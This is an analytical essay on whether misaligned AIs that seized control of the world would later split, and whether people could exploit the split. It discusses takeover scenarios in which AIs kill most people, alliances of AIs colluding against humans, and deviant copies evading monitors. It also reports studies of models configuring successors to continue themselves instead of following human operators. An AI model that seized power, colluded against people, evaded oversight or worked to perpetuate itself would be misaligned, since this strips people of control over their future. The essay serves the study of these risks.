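# Whether a split among victorious AIs would give humanity a second chance

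## What a split and a second chance would mean

If AI systems took control of the world against people's wishes and later fell out with one another, the split might give any surviving people an opening. One side could want human help, or could protect people to spite its rivals, and a ruler at war has less attention to spare for its subjects. People could also die in large numbers in a war they had no part in starting. Most writing on AI takeover concerns how it might happen and how to prevent it. Discussion of what would follow a split among the winners is limited to scattered paragraphs that often use different terms, so the terminology needs some care.

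### The victors

A misaligned AI is one whose goals conflict with what its developers, and people in general, intend. "Goal" here refers to behaviour. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, uses game theory to model bargaining between people and AI. In this model, an AI population's preferences summarise what its members reliably do and imply nothing about their inner states. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) lists as a common misconception the idea that a misaligned AI would have to be conscious to pose a threat.

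Misalignment comes in degrees and does not require hostility. In Mohseni's model, a number α between 0 and 1 sets how much weight the AI gives to human welfare relative to its own output. An AI with α = 0 has nothing against people, but it gives them resources only as payment for what they supply.

An AI takeover occurs when misaligned AI systems gain effectively all power without people's agreement. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* uses nearly this definition, and excludes cases in which AIs get their power from people through deals that the AIs then largely keep. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) emphasizes people's loss of control over their own future. Neither account requires that anyone die. In AI 2027, a detailed fictional scenario of a race between American and Chinese AI developers, people probably lose their last real chance of control in December 2027, and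 the AI kills almost everyone in mid-2030. Most people grow richer and healthier for much of the time in between.

The word "effectively" implies that some people remain, with some skills and perhaps some capacity to make trouble. After a takeover, people could bargain only with what they still had. If they had nothing, a split among the AIs could help them only by accident or through some AI's goodwill.

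After a takeover, power might be held by many copies of one AI or by an alliance of different AIs. In AI 2027, 400,000 copies of a system named Agent-5 share a memory bank and work as a "near-perfect hive mind". Shared memory is one of several techniques that might keep copies united. The scenario also includes an alliance, in which Agent-5 and a Chinese counterpart with somewhat different misaligned goals agree to support each other's interests against people. A contributor to the online discussion *Why do they collude with each other* expects AIs in such a pact to ensure that each keeps some bargaining power after the takeover, since none could rely on the others' promises. Allies who did this would also keep the means to leave the alliance.

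However, an alliance can turn into a single AI. In AI 2027, the two systems jointly design a successor, Consensus-1, which inherits the values of both and replaces them. By the time Consensus-1 kills people, there is no rival AI they could turn to.

A faction is a group of victorious AI systems that acts on its own goals against other such groups. Allied AIs have different goals from the start, but copies of one AI would have to develop them. The usual suggestion is that this would happen through value drift, a gradual change in an AI's goals through learning, modification or replacement. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), an essay comparing worlds with one dominant AI and worlds with many, points out that almost any random direction of drift leads away from human values. That point concerns aligned AIs. If the AIs were already misaligned, drift could make the copies' goals diverge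 without bringing any of them closer to human values.

### Bostrom's singleton

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the standard term for a world with one ruler, "singleton". *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from outside or inside, and has effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a superintelligent machine, a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or even a moral code that everyone follows because everyone else enforces it.

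Bostrom adds that a singleton "need not be monolithic" and could contain an enormous variety of agents pursuing different goals, as a liberal democracy does. An alliance of AIs is therefore a singleton even if they quarrel, provided that they accept a common decision and none of them can overthrow it. If each member could ruin the others, the alliance is not a singleton, however well they get along.

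Bostrom writes that a singleton, once formed, "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies develop far enough to let it stop internal challenges before they emerge. An order that breaks up has lost the power to put down internal threats, or never had it, so by Bostrom's definition it is not a singleton at that point. Calling the victorious AIs a singleton therefore assumes that they hold together for now, but doesn't settle whether they would split later. That depends on how well the security technology works against the AIs that live under it, who may also be the ones who run it.

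Bostrom's worry about bad singletons also explains why anyone would hope for a split. When one state among many goes bad, other states may overtake or invade it, some of its people may emigrate, and better-run societies nearby may inspire reform. None of this can happen under a bad singleton, because there is nobody outside it. A split would bring back rivals and borders, but not necessarily a better-run society to emigrate to or learn from, since every faction in a victorious AI order is misaligned.

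### Quarrels, partitions and wars

"Split" can refer to situations that would affect humans very differently. AIs that argue over what to do with Jupiter but abide by the result still have a working system for making decisions together. Some of them might listen sympathetically to humans, but no side would need outside allies. In the strict sense, a split begins when factions stop accepting common decisions, which can lead to peaceful partition or armed conflict.

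In a partition, the factions divide resources and leave each other alone. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, works through an example. Two misaligned AIs, Agent-4 and Deep-2, build up conventional and biological weapons and then open talks with Elara-3, an American AI that is on people's side. Deep-2 gets half of space, and Agent-4 and Elara-3 get a quarter each. Elara-3 also gets Earth, which the other two care little about. People end up with a planet and a share of the galaxies, but the scenario stops short of a takeover, and Elara-3 represents people in the talks and would probably win an all-out war. After a takeover by misaligned AIs, people would have no such AI to negotiate for them.

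In an armed conflict, factions try to destroy or disable one another, though it need not look like war as people know it. *The polarity problem*, a draft paper by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein on whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future, counts as an attack any action by an AI that permanently disempowers an actor without a defence in place. A silent intrusion into a rival's data centre would meet that definition. Fighting of that kind might barely affect people, but fighting over power stations, ports or farmland could kill many. Collateral harm is the death and damage suffered by people who are not the target of a conflict.

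The AI Futures Project scenario treats it as plausible either that a partition deal holds or that it collapses into world war, and it follows the peaceful branch in large part because that was easier to model. Gatlen, in *AI 2027 Response*, doubts that two AIs of unequal ability could verify each other's honesty well enough to build a joint successor, and thinks they might prefer to fight. But factions that rejected a merger would still have other ways to settle. DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, uses "bargaining" for any attempt to resolve a dispute over resources, from litigation to diplomacy.

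### Grades of second chance

A second chance is an improvement in people's position after a takeover. The smallest such improvement is survival, where people live who would have died if the AIs had stayed united. Survival alone can leave people with very little. Redwood Research describes an AI that boils the oceans and destroys the biosphere but keeps people alive in a shelter because it cares about them very slightly.

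Protected autonomy is the middle grade. People run their own affairs in some territory or some part of life, and one faction defends this arrangement against the others, or at least does not end it. Their autonomy depends on that faction's tolerance, and they could lose everything if its goals or fortunes changed.

Regaining control means that people again decide their common future and no AI can overrule them. The absence of an AI ruler would not be enough. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) starts from theories in which human decision-making can erode past a threshold, after which the skills, institutions and political standing needed to reclaim it may no longer exist. If those theories are right, the AIs could destroy each other completely and still leave people unable to govern themselves, at least for a long time.

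How good any of these outcomes looks depends on what it is compared with, as Mohseni's model shows. If bargaining with the AI fails, people get (1 − δ)*b*, where *b* is human welfare before AI and δ is the fraction of it that they lose. If δ is 0.9, for example, people without a deal have a tenth of their former welfare. A deal that gives them two tenths doubles their welfare but still leaves them 80% worse off than before AI existed. Mohseni compares relations between people and AI with the world before AI because he is examining the hope that AI will make people better off. A second chance only has to be better than what people would have had under AI rulers who stayed united.

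### What has to go right

For people to gain by bargaining with divided AI rulers, six conditions have to hold.

1. People survive until the split, in sufficient numbers and with enough freedom of action to do something about it.
2. The victorious order splits, in the strict sense of factions that reject a common decision.
3. The factions fail to settle without people. If they divide the world between themselves in an afternoon, nobody comes looking for human allies.
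4. People have something that a faction wants. This is leverage: what people can withhold from an AI, or the cost they can impose on it if it refuses their terms. Withholding matters less as the AI's independence rises, independence being the fraction of its full output that it can produce without any human contribution.
5. A faction makes a deal with people and keeps it. The obstacle here is the commitment problem: a party whose power is rising cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms later, when it will be strong enough to ignore them.
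6. What people gain exceeds the harm that the conflict does to them.

The probabilities of the first five steps multiply. If each step had a 50% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, all five would hold about 3% of the time. At 80% each, the figure is about 33%. Nobody has good estimates for the individual steps, so these numbers only illustrate how quickly a chain of fairly likely events becomes unlikely.

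The conditions are also hard to meet together. Factions that cannot make credible promises are more likely to fail to reach a settlement, which satisfies the third condition. But a faction that cannot make a credible promise to another superintelligence is unlikely to manage one to people, who have fewer ways to check its behavior. The hopeful case therefore needs AIs that people can trust even though the AIs cannot trust each other, or some mechanism that makes their promises credible to people but not to each other.

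Humans might survive a split among AIs without having any leverage or making a deal. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022), a student dissertation, suggests that one AI might block another's attempt to exterminate people because the extermination would benefit its rival. Protected autonomy could conceivably come about the same way, if two factions preferred a human buffer between them to a common border.

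### The two positions

Wu makes the hopeful case with a Chinese proverb in which a snipe and a clam fight and the fisherman profits. Wu argues that AIs would deal with their powerful rivals first, and that people could meanwhile recover and quietly build up strength, so that they "may even regain some of their power". Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that small states often gain influence by joining larger coalitions, and think people might do the same. They prefer a world of several AIs overall, partly because some of the AIs might be aligned. A takeover by misaligned AIs rules out that possibility, but the point about coalitions doesn't depend on any of the AIs being aligned.

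On the pessimistic view, people never get to negotiate. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* compares people to a tribe that tries to play two colonial powers against each other. The powers hate each other, but they talk to each other faster, more often and with better understanding than either talks to the tribe, and they reach a bargain at the tribe's expense. If the AIs fail to reach a bargain, people could end up as a "civilian casualty" of a long war between them, a danger that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein themselves raise.

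### The kinds of evidence

No AI order of this kind exists, and even the premise is disputed. In a 2023 review quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rose Hadshar concluded that the evidence did not justify great confidence either that power-seeking by misaligned AIs is a major threat to humanity's existence or that it is no such threat at all.

Small changes in a formal model's assumptions can reverse its result. In *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), an AI that is misaligned, acquisitive and stronger than people still limits what it takes from them, because taking everything would make them flee and reduce its future income. This result holds only if the AI wants what people produce. Few models cover several AIs and people at once. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) mentions the strategy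 of playing AIs off against each other but describes such interactions as difficult to formalise. It offers only a conjecture about many AIs, which is that some conflict is unavoidable if even one has an incentive to seize power.

Scenarios such as AI 2027 establish less than formal models do. They show that a sequence of events is coherent, but the writers choose what happens at each branch. Informal arguments like Wu's can identify a mechanism without measuring its strength. Tests of current AI systems show how those systems treat copies, rivals and people, but none of the systems tested has held power over anyone. History has many examples of conquerors who fell out with each other and weaker peoples who tried to benefit, but the conquerors were human, and many needed local food, labour and guides.

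## Whether copies of one AI would stay united

If a single AI took over the world and ran as hundreds of thousands of copies, they would all start with the same weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. For the copies to split, their goals would normally have to diverge, and whatever kept the copies in line would have to miss the change or fail to correct it.

Some goals, though, set identical copies against each other from the start. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a Forethought report by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman on how long an AI-run institution could hold to its goals, makes this point about digital copies of human brains. People want some things for themselves, so two copies of one person could come into conflict, each pursuing its own happiness. Copies of an AI that wants as many solar panels as possible don't have this problem, because it makes no difference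 which copy builds the panels. Copies of an AI that wants to keep itself running might, depending on what "itself" refers to.

In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) changed what models mean by "I". They trained five models on short dialogues that defined "I" as the model's weights, its running process, its model family, its goal or its preferences, and made a separate version for each definition. The dialogues expressed no wishes, including a wish to survive. Before this training, the models called an identical deployment "me" in fewer than 1% of answers. Afterwards, versions that identified with their weights did so in 70% of answers, and versions that identified with a single running process did so in 0%. When a maintainer proposed to shut them down and hand their work to an identical deployment, the weights versions approved 74% of the time and the process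 versions 11%. The models were picking from labelled options in imaginary situations, and Hao and Ho trained each version only once, so nobody knows whether the models would act on these answers. But the results suggest that copies' willingness to give way to each other depends partly on training, which a victorious AI would control.

### How copies could come to differ

A copy that manages a port or designs chips has to keep learning, and learning may change its goals. Humans seem to store their values across many habits and intuitions, and if AIs do the same, new experience could occasionally shift their goals. Forethought notes that this wouldn't happen if an AI's goals were separate from the rest of its thinking, for instance as an explicit formula. Goals also depend on concepts, whose meaning can change as an AI learns more. Two copies might come to disagree about what their shared goal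 requires while each believed it had stayed loyal.

Specialised work could widen these differences. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked models' internal activity during long simulated conversations. The models moved furthest from their usual helpful-assistant character when discussing therapy and philosophy, and only slightly when coding or writing. *ContextEcho* (2026) found more drift in coding. It tested 23 models at points within long coding sessions, one of which ran to 9,643 steps. Some models drifted almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Compressing the session's history did not reliably reset them. However, the models were often continuing another model's session, and the changes were mainly in tone and self-descriptions. A copy that changed in these ways during long specialised work may still have the same goals.

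*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) looked at values directly, in simulated societies whose members each had an assigned persona and set of values. Under strict scoring, 1.9% of personas played by GPT-4o and 6.4% of those played by Gemma-4-E4B, a small Google model, changed their values during the conversations. The overall mix of values in the population was still distorted. Even a low rate can produce many deviants in a large population. Among the 400,000 copies in AI 2027, 1.9% would be 7,600, although there is no reason to expect that exact rate in a different system.

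The victor would probably also build better versions of itself. Unlike copying a file, training a new model does not preserve an AI's goals exactly, so the victor would face the same alignment problem that its human developers failed to solve. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) proposes a test of how much an agent changes when its underlying model is replaced but its memories, persona and rules are kept. A change in behaviour counts as identity drift only if it is larger than the difference between two runs of the old model. An upgrade that reached only half of the victor's copies could divide them into two groups with different goals.

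Some AIs might try hard to prevent this. Hao and Ho asked their models to configure a more capable successor. The untrained models told the successor to follow the human operator 96% of the time. Models that identified with their family, goal or preferences instead made the successor a continuation of themselves in 43% to 48% of answers. An AI with this tendency would have a motive to pass on its goals intact, but it would still need a way to do it.

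Distance would make it harder for copies to correct each other. On Earth they could exchange messages in a fraction of a second, but a message to the nearest star takes more than four years. Forethought thinks that colonies too far apart to communicate could still keep identical values, and could agree before separating on how to settle any differences if they later met. For people on Earth, a quarrel between distant colonies would come late and might never reach them.

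Lastly, copies that gather more resources and use them to run more copies of themselves become more common, whatever their goals. This kind of selection can turn a rare deviation into a large faction.

### How a victor could keep its copies loyal

Forethought argues that an institution with unchallenged military and economic power could keep its goals for at least millions of years. Forethought assumes that people have learned to align AI, and expressly leaves aside what would happen after an AI takeover. But the safeguards it describes would preserve bad goals as well as good ones, and a victorious AI could adopt these safeguards if it could align new systems with itself.

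Error-corrected storage is the simplest safeguard. Hardware faults occasionally change a stored digit. If the institution keeps several copies of its data and uses the most common version, the chance that random damage corrupts the majority falls exponentially with the number of copies. It can protect a computation in the same way, by running each step on several machines and passing on the most common result. A computation of *w* operations then requires a total number of operations proportional to *w* log *w*, which is practical even when *w* is huge. Storing the data in many distant places protects it from earthquakes and fires. These measures preserve a record of the original goals, but they don't stop a running AI from changing its goals in response to what it learns.

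An institution can deal with that problem by resetting an AI to an earlier, well-tested state as often as it likes. For a difficult or high-stakes decision, it can start a fresh copy of the original AI and ask for a ruling. That copy has had no time to drift, but learning enough about the case to judge it could affect its values too. Forethought therefore suggests briefing several fresh copies in different ways and having them compare their conclusions. Frequent resets suit short tasks, but resetting a copy that had spent years on a research project would erase what it had learned.

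For longer tasks, fresh copies would supervise experienced ones. In research, for example, they might have to approve every new design. They could also put an experienced copy through simulated crises to test its loyalty, and examine its internal computations for signs of changed goals. Simulations alone would not be enough, because a disloyal copy could behave well until it met a signal its testers could not produce. The testers would have to catch such a copy by examining its internal computations. Forethought considers it more likely than not that an institution willing to commit the resources could build AIs transparent enough for this.

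The supervisors would also check that each copy intended to follow a central interpretation of the institution's goal. If copies interpreted the goal for themselves, those in different parts of the system might develop slightly different values and come into conflict. A single interpreter would be a single point of failure, so Forethought suggests having several, which would settle their disagreements before anyone else acted on a ruling. The interpreting copies could still split, but they would be few and closely watched.

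Automated security forces would remove another source of instability. Many human regimes have fallen because soldiers or police launched a coup or let one happen. If AIs that shared the regime's goals did this work, there would be no human soldiers or police to defect, and there could be enough AIs to watch everyone else. But the AIs could still defect if their own goals drifted, so this safeguard depends on the other safeguards. If AIs took over, their soldiers would be copies of the ruler from the beginning, and drift among them would produce factions that were already armed.

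Forethought calls its arguments about storing goals and resisting outside challengers solid, and those about aligning AIs and preventing drift somewhat less certain. It knows of no convincing objection to complete stability, but it has no argument that rules out every source of drift. Overall, it thinks an institution could more likely than not eliminate internal drift for practical purposes. A very cautious institution could improve its chances by forbidding its AIs to study philosophy or by halting technological progress. A halt might suit a victor content to stay on Earth, but one that wanted to settle other solar systems would need new technology.

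### Majority votes and shared drift

Forethought also proposes majority votes among copies with slightly different backgrounds. Suppose each copy makes a disloyal decision 1% of the time, independently of the others. A panel of three makes a disloyal decision only when at least two copies do, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. With five copies, the probability falls to about 0.001%.

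If half of each copy's errors have a cause that affects all the copies, such as a flaw in their original training or a persuasive argument they have all read, the whole panel errs together 0.5% of the time. Three copies then fail about 17 times as often as they did when their errors were independent, and adding voters barely helps. If all the errors have shared causes, the panel does no better than one copy. Forethought recommends voting only as a defense against drift that is effectively random.

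On factual questions, copies of a current model share most of their errors. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.51 million answers from 15 models to 529 questions that call for rough numerical estimates. About 91% of the variation in a typical model's errors came from error shared by all its answers to the same question. Thirty answers from one model were about as informative as 1.1 independent ones. Averaging the thirty reduced the error by 1.7% in the median case, whereas averaging independent answers with no shared bias would have reduced it by 74% to 79%. When the copies debated, their answers moved closer together but the shared error remained.

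Using different models helps less than one might expect. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. When models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often when they were both wrong, which is a bad sign for votes among highly capable AIs. However, making a wrong estimate is different from changing goals, and the models that Fortuna and Bertalanič tested were small.

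Copies may also drift in character in the same way. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) discusses the idea that a model talking without a human partner settles into whatever character its training reinforced most. If so, copies left to themselves would tend to settle into the same character. Resets could still correct this drift, since a fresh copy has not been through those conversations. They would not correct a flaw in the original, or a change caused by information that any judge of the case has to learn.

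Drift in the copies' goals would not necessarily divide them. If every copy changed in the same way, they would stay united behind a new goal. If a few copies changed at random, the majority could outvote and reset them. A split would require large groups of copies to drift in different directions, with each group's members changing in the same way. Specialised work or an upgrade to only some copies could produce such groups while people were still around to benefit.

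### Copies policing copies

A selection result in Mohseni's model of relations between people and AI helps to show when deviant copies would spread. Some AI variants leave a share of resources to people, and others keep everything. Each variant grows in proportion to what it keeps. With probability *q*, monitors detect a variant that keeps everything and remove a fraction σ of its resources, so the expected sanction is σ*q*. The selfish variants spread if the expected sanction is smaller than the share the others give up.

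The same mathematics applies to a victor policing its own copies, though Mohseni does not use it that way. The one change is to replace the share left to people with *c*, the fraction of its resources that a loyal copy spends on the common goal and a deviant spends on multiplying. Deviants then spread if σ*q* is smaller than *c*.

The victor's monitors would presumably be copies too. As deviants become more common, more of the monitors are deviants, which in the model do not report other deviants. If *z* is the deviants' share of the population and *q*₀ is the detection rate when there are none, then *q* = *q*₀(1 − *z*). Provided that the initial expected sanction is larger than the cost of loyalty, there is a tipping point at

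*z* = 1 − *c* / (σ*q*₀).

Deviants die out if their share of the population is below the tipping point, and take over if it is above. With a cost of loyalty of 0.1 and an initial expected sanction of 0.4 (for example, a 50% chance of detection and a loss of 80% of resources), the tipping point is 75%, so a victor that began with almost no deviants would be safe from gradual infiltration. If deviants got better at hiding and the initial expected sanction fell to 0.12, the tipping point would drop to about 17%.

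This probably understates the victor's security in some respects. A victor that decided centrally which copies to run could stop deviants from multiplying, however much they hoarded. Deviants with different goals would have little reason to protect each other, and might report each other to remove a competitor. On the other hand, a faulty update could change most of the copies at once and put the population above the tipping point before the loyal copies noticed. In the model, either the loyal copies or the deviants eventually win, so no division between them lasts. People would therefore have only a limited time to benefit from a split, unless the factions fought or agreed to a partition first.

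### Whether copies of current models cooperate

Copies with different goals might still work together if each expected the others to reason as it did. The standard test is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A player who expects a copy to make the same choice has a selfish reason to cooperate.

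In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play this game once, giving each a score from 0% to 100% for how similar the other player was. Six models always defected at 0%, became fully cooperative at scores between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score, and GPT-4o chose more or less at random. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time when the score was 80%, but never when it was 100%. In their written reasoning, the models mostly justified cooperation as the best way to serve their own interests. For most of these models, then, similarity could support cooperation without shared goals.

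Cooperation was much harder to sustain with more than two players. A formula that Kundu and colleagues derive for players who take similarity into account partly explains why. If there are *n* players and each pair has similarity *b*, the players can fall short of their best common strategy by up to 1 − *b*^(*n*−1) of the range of possible payoffs. At a similarity of 99%, the maximum shortfall is 1% for two players and 63% for a hundred. The loss disappears in games that meet a further technical condition, but small differences between copies can matter more as their number grows.

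*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found a similar pattern among copies of the same model that knew they were copies but could not communicate. In most types of two-player game, several models did better than the Nash equilibrium, the outcome where no player can gain by changing only its own move. In team games they coordinated far less reliably. Copies that ran the world together could talk to each other, so they may coordinate better than these results suggest.

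Results from repeated games are less consistent. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) reports games in which four copies of a model played 20 rounds. In each round, every player received 10 points and chose how many to put into a common pot, which grew by 60% before being shared. Over 50 games per setting, copies that knew they were playing against themselves mostly gave more than copies that knew only that their opponents were AIs. Claude Sonnet 4, instructed to favour the group, gave up to 2.5 points more per round. Llama 4, instructed to be selfish, gave less when it knew it was playing against itself. Only 7 of the 12 comparisons were statistically significant. In earlier two-player experiments, falsely telling models that they were facing themselves often made them less generous. Believing that they face copies evidently affects how these models play, but it does not reliably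 make them cooperate.

### What Moltbook was taken to show

Moltbook, an online forum where AI agents post, comment and vote, has been the largest public gathering of agents so far. It reported more than 1.5 million sign-ups by 2 February 2026, according to *Let There Be Claws* (2026), and *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) later put the number of registered agents at over two million. An online essay, *AI identity is not tied to its model*, argues that these agents identified more with their context (their memories and history) than with their weights. One agent, Pith, moved from a Claude model to the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and compared the change to "waking up in a different body". Another spent almost all its time spreading hadith, the reported sayings of the prophet Muhammad. If future AIs are like this, the essay argues, copies of one AI would behave less like a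 single ruler than a civilisation, and any of them could join a rival.

A commenter replied that this was almost completely false. The commenter argued that training gives models a drive to do what their users want and that context only tells them what that is, so an agent surrounded by hadith posts hadith. To show that context does not override values, the commenter described a long racist conversation, generated with another model, that led up to a request to help plan a genocide, which Claude Opus refused. The essay's author answered that training still leaves a wide range of permitted values. For example, Claude will support any religion in the right context, and that could be enough to put copies on opposite sides of a conflict. The commenter conceded that context might matter a great deal when an AI becomes superintelligent.

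Moltbook cannot settle the disagreement. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that the vocabulary of agents' profiles overlapped with that of their posts by only 2.3%, and that 97.9% of agents never posted in a community matching their profile. Pith's posts about its identity may be an equally poor guide to its behaviour. Human owners also set up and prompt the agents, and *Let There Be Claws* points out that the public record doesn't show how much of the activity was the agents' own.

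A more basic limitation of the experiments on current models is that none of the models had any power to divide. A far more capable AI might be able to read its copies' goals directly from their weights and correct them before a faction formed, but its deviant copies might also be far better at hiding. The essay on Moltbook emphasizes diversity but accepts that superintelligent agents with different values might negotiate so well that they acted as one. In that case, the copies could come to hold very different values without splitting.

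## Whether an alliance of different AIs would outlast its victory

Allied AIs with different goals would disagree about what to do with the world even before they took it, so they could split without their goals drifting apart. While people could still shut them down, they would have good reason to put the disagreement aside. An AI that turned on its partners too early might lose everything to people, and there would be little to divide yet. Victory would remove that danger and give them a world to divide. Human alliances have often broken up at this point, as the American-Soviet one did after 1945.

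*Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict* (Ke, Konrad and Morath, 2013) tested whether victorious allies would fight each other, in a laboratory experiment with 282 students. Two allies competed against a third player for a prize of 450 tokens, and each side's chance of winning depended on how many tokens it spent. If the allies won, they could split the prize equally or spend more tokens fighting each other for all of it. A player who cared only about money would always split, since half the prize was 225 tokens and a fight was worth about 112 on average. Even so, 24% of victorious alliances fought. When the peaceful split was 70/30, 54.5% fought, although the smaller share was still worth more than a fight. Former allies who fought spent an average of 165 tokens each, which together came to almost three quarters of the prize.

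Promises made no difference to whether allies fought. In one version of the experiment, the allies publicly declared beforehand whether they would split or fight. About 89% of declarations were for splitting, but 25.4% of the victorious alliances fought anyway. Ke and colleagues think many players wanted to do better than their partner, a motive AIs may not share. But one would expect the same result for promises from any allies, human or not, who lose nothing by breaking their word.

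### Two victors and three

The number of allies may matter as much as their motives. *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006) models allies who cannot make binding promises. Each ally has a fixed strength, and any group with more than half of the alliance's total strength can permanently expel the rest. Those who remain divide a fixed stock of resources in proportion to their strength.

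In this model, the stronger of two unequal allies expels the weaker and takes everything. Three allies can stay together if none is stronger than the other two combined. Suppose their strengths are 3, 4 and 5. The two weaker allies could expel the strongest, but the ally with strength 4 would then expel the one with strength 3, which therefore refuses to take part. The other two possible plots fail for the same reason. If there is a fourth ally with strength 10, the other three eliminate it and then stay together. Under majority rule, adding or removing one member always destabilises a stable alliance, so an alliance that lost a member to an accident or a merger could break up.

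Under the model, a weaker AI might have a reason to hesitate before eliminating people. If two AIs have strengths of 5 and 4 and people have a strength of 3, the weaker AI needs people as a counterweight, because the stronger AI would eliminate it next. But people can only protect the weaker AI if their strength exceeds the gap between the two AIs, so a strength of 0.5 would not be enough. After a takeover, people would probably be too weak to make a difference unless the AIs were almost exactly equal.

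The model also assumes that expelling an ally destroys nothing and that the stronger side always wins. Real wars are destructive and their outcomes are uncertain, which gives even rivals who don't trust each other a reason to look for a deal.

### Why there is usually a deal to be had

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) starts from the wastefulness of war. If two factions are equally likely to win a war that would destroy 20% of all resources, each can expect 40% from fighting. Any division that gives each more than 40% is better for both. War has similar costs in almost every dispute, so a rational explanation of war has to identify what stops the rivals from finding such a division. Fearon considers three possible answers.

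One obstacle to a peaceful division is private information. If each faction believes that it has a 65% chance of winning, each expects 52% of the resources from a war, and no division can give both that much. They could try to correct each other's estimates, but each would get a better deal by exaggerating its strength. Honest evidence may also be too dangerous to share. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan was stronger than Russia believed. Russia would have had no reason to trust Japan's statements about the quality of its forces, and explaining how Japan planned to win could have ruined the plan.

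Second, the rivals may want something they cannot divide. Fearon finds this explanation less convincing, because rivals can usually compensate each other, take turns or draw lots. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that such cases are really commitment problems. Rivals could draw lots for an indivisible prize, for example, if they could trust the loser to accept the result. Most of what AIs would want, such as energy, matter and computing power, is easy to divide. An AI whose goal required that no other AI exist would be an exception.

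The remaining problem is commitment. Fearon compares some rivals to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. With no sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to. Repeated encounters don't help, because the victim of a betrayal would not survive to retaliate. If whichever faction struck first had a 65% chance of winning, each could expect 52% from a surprise attack. Both would then want more than half, so again no division would satisfy them.

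Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first has often been enough to cause a war between states, since states have lived at peace for years with the same weapons they later used. He thinks this advantage mainly makes other disputes harder to settle. AIs that could disable one another by silently breaking into data centres might gain far more from striking first than any army has.

A less destructive war is also harder to avoid. If fighting destroyed only 2% of resources instead of 20%, a deal would save very little, and a small disagreement about who would win could rule it out.

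### What a rising faction cannot promise

Fearon thinks that in practice, worry about a rival's growing power matters more than the advantage of striking first. A numerical example shows how a shift in power can cause a war between factions that agree about all the facts.

Suppose factions A and B will divide one unit of resources in each of ten periods. If they fight, the war destroys 20% of the resources from then on, and the winner gets the rest. B has a 0.5 chance of winning now but only a 0.2 chance from the second period on, because A is improving faster. Fighting now gives B an expected 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = 4 units.

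If B keeps the peace, A can offer it all of the first unit. From then on, A needs to give B only what B could expect from a war, which is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 units per period. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 9 × 0.16 = 2.44 units to B, and B attacks.

Both lose by fighting, since it is worth 4 units to A as well and so wastes 2 of the 10. If A could bind itself to give B 0.4 units in every period, B would have no reason to attack, and A would keep 6 units. A would agree to this, and even to somewhat more. But A can't make B believe that it will still give 0.4 in the fifth period, when 0.16 would be enough to keep B from attacking. As Fearon points out, a declining power in this position fears the peace it will have to accept, rather than a later attack.

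The speed of the change matters more than its size. Suppose B's chance of winning fell from 0.5 to 0.2 in equal steps over the ten periods. A could then prevent a war without making any promises, by giving B 0.64 units in the first period and slightly less in each later period. Each transfer would compensate B for what it lost by waiting. Powell likewise concludes that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several kinds of war that look quite different.

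AIs may be especially prone to such shifts. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the theory to conflict between AIs and people, and notes that AI abilities can jump suddenly as computing power grows or as AIs improve themselves. Either of two AI factions could make such a jump. Powell's analysis also covers disputes over things that affect future bargaining power. Computing power is one example, since a faction that gave up data centres in exchange for peace would be weaker in the next round of talks.

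A long future makes this problem worse. If only three periods remained in the example, peace would be worth 1.32 units to B and war 1.2, so B would not attack, but with four periods it would. Ke and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by McBride and Skaperdas with a similar result, in which people fought more when the future mattered more, because defeating a rival ended the conflict for good. AIs with plans for the next billion years would have much to gain from ending a rivalry early.

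### How AIs might bind themselves

Human rivals rely on courts, hostages, reputation and allies to make their promises credible. AIs could use some of these, and they might also have methods that people lack.

The simplest way for the AIs to preserve their alliance is to stay dependent on each other. If one faction ran the power stations and another made the chips, neither could destroy the other without losing something it needed. This would work only until one of them learned to do both jobs, and a faction that expected betrayal would have a strong reason to learn.

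AIs might also read each other's code. Game theorists study this with games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) defines a program equilibrium as a situation in which neither player could do better by replacing its program. Suppose A and B both submit "keep the peace if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise fight". They keep the peace, and neither can gain by changing its program, because any change starts a fight. Two selfish players can therefore cooperate even if they meet only once.

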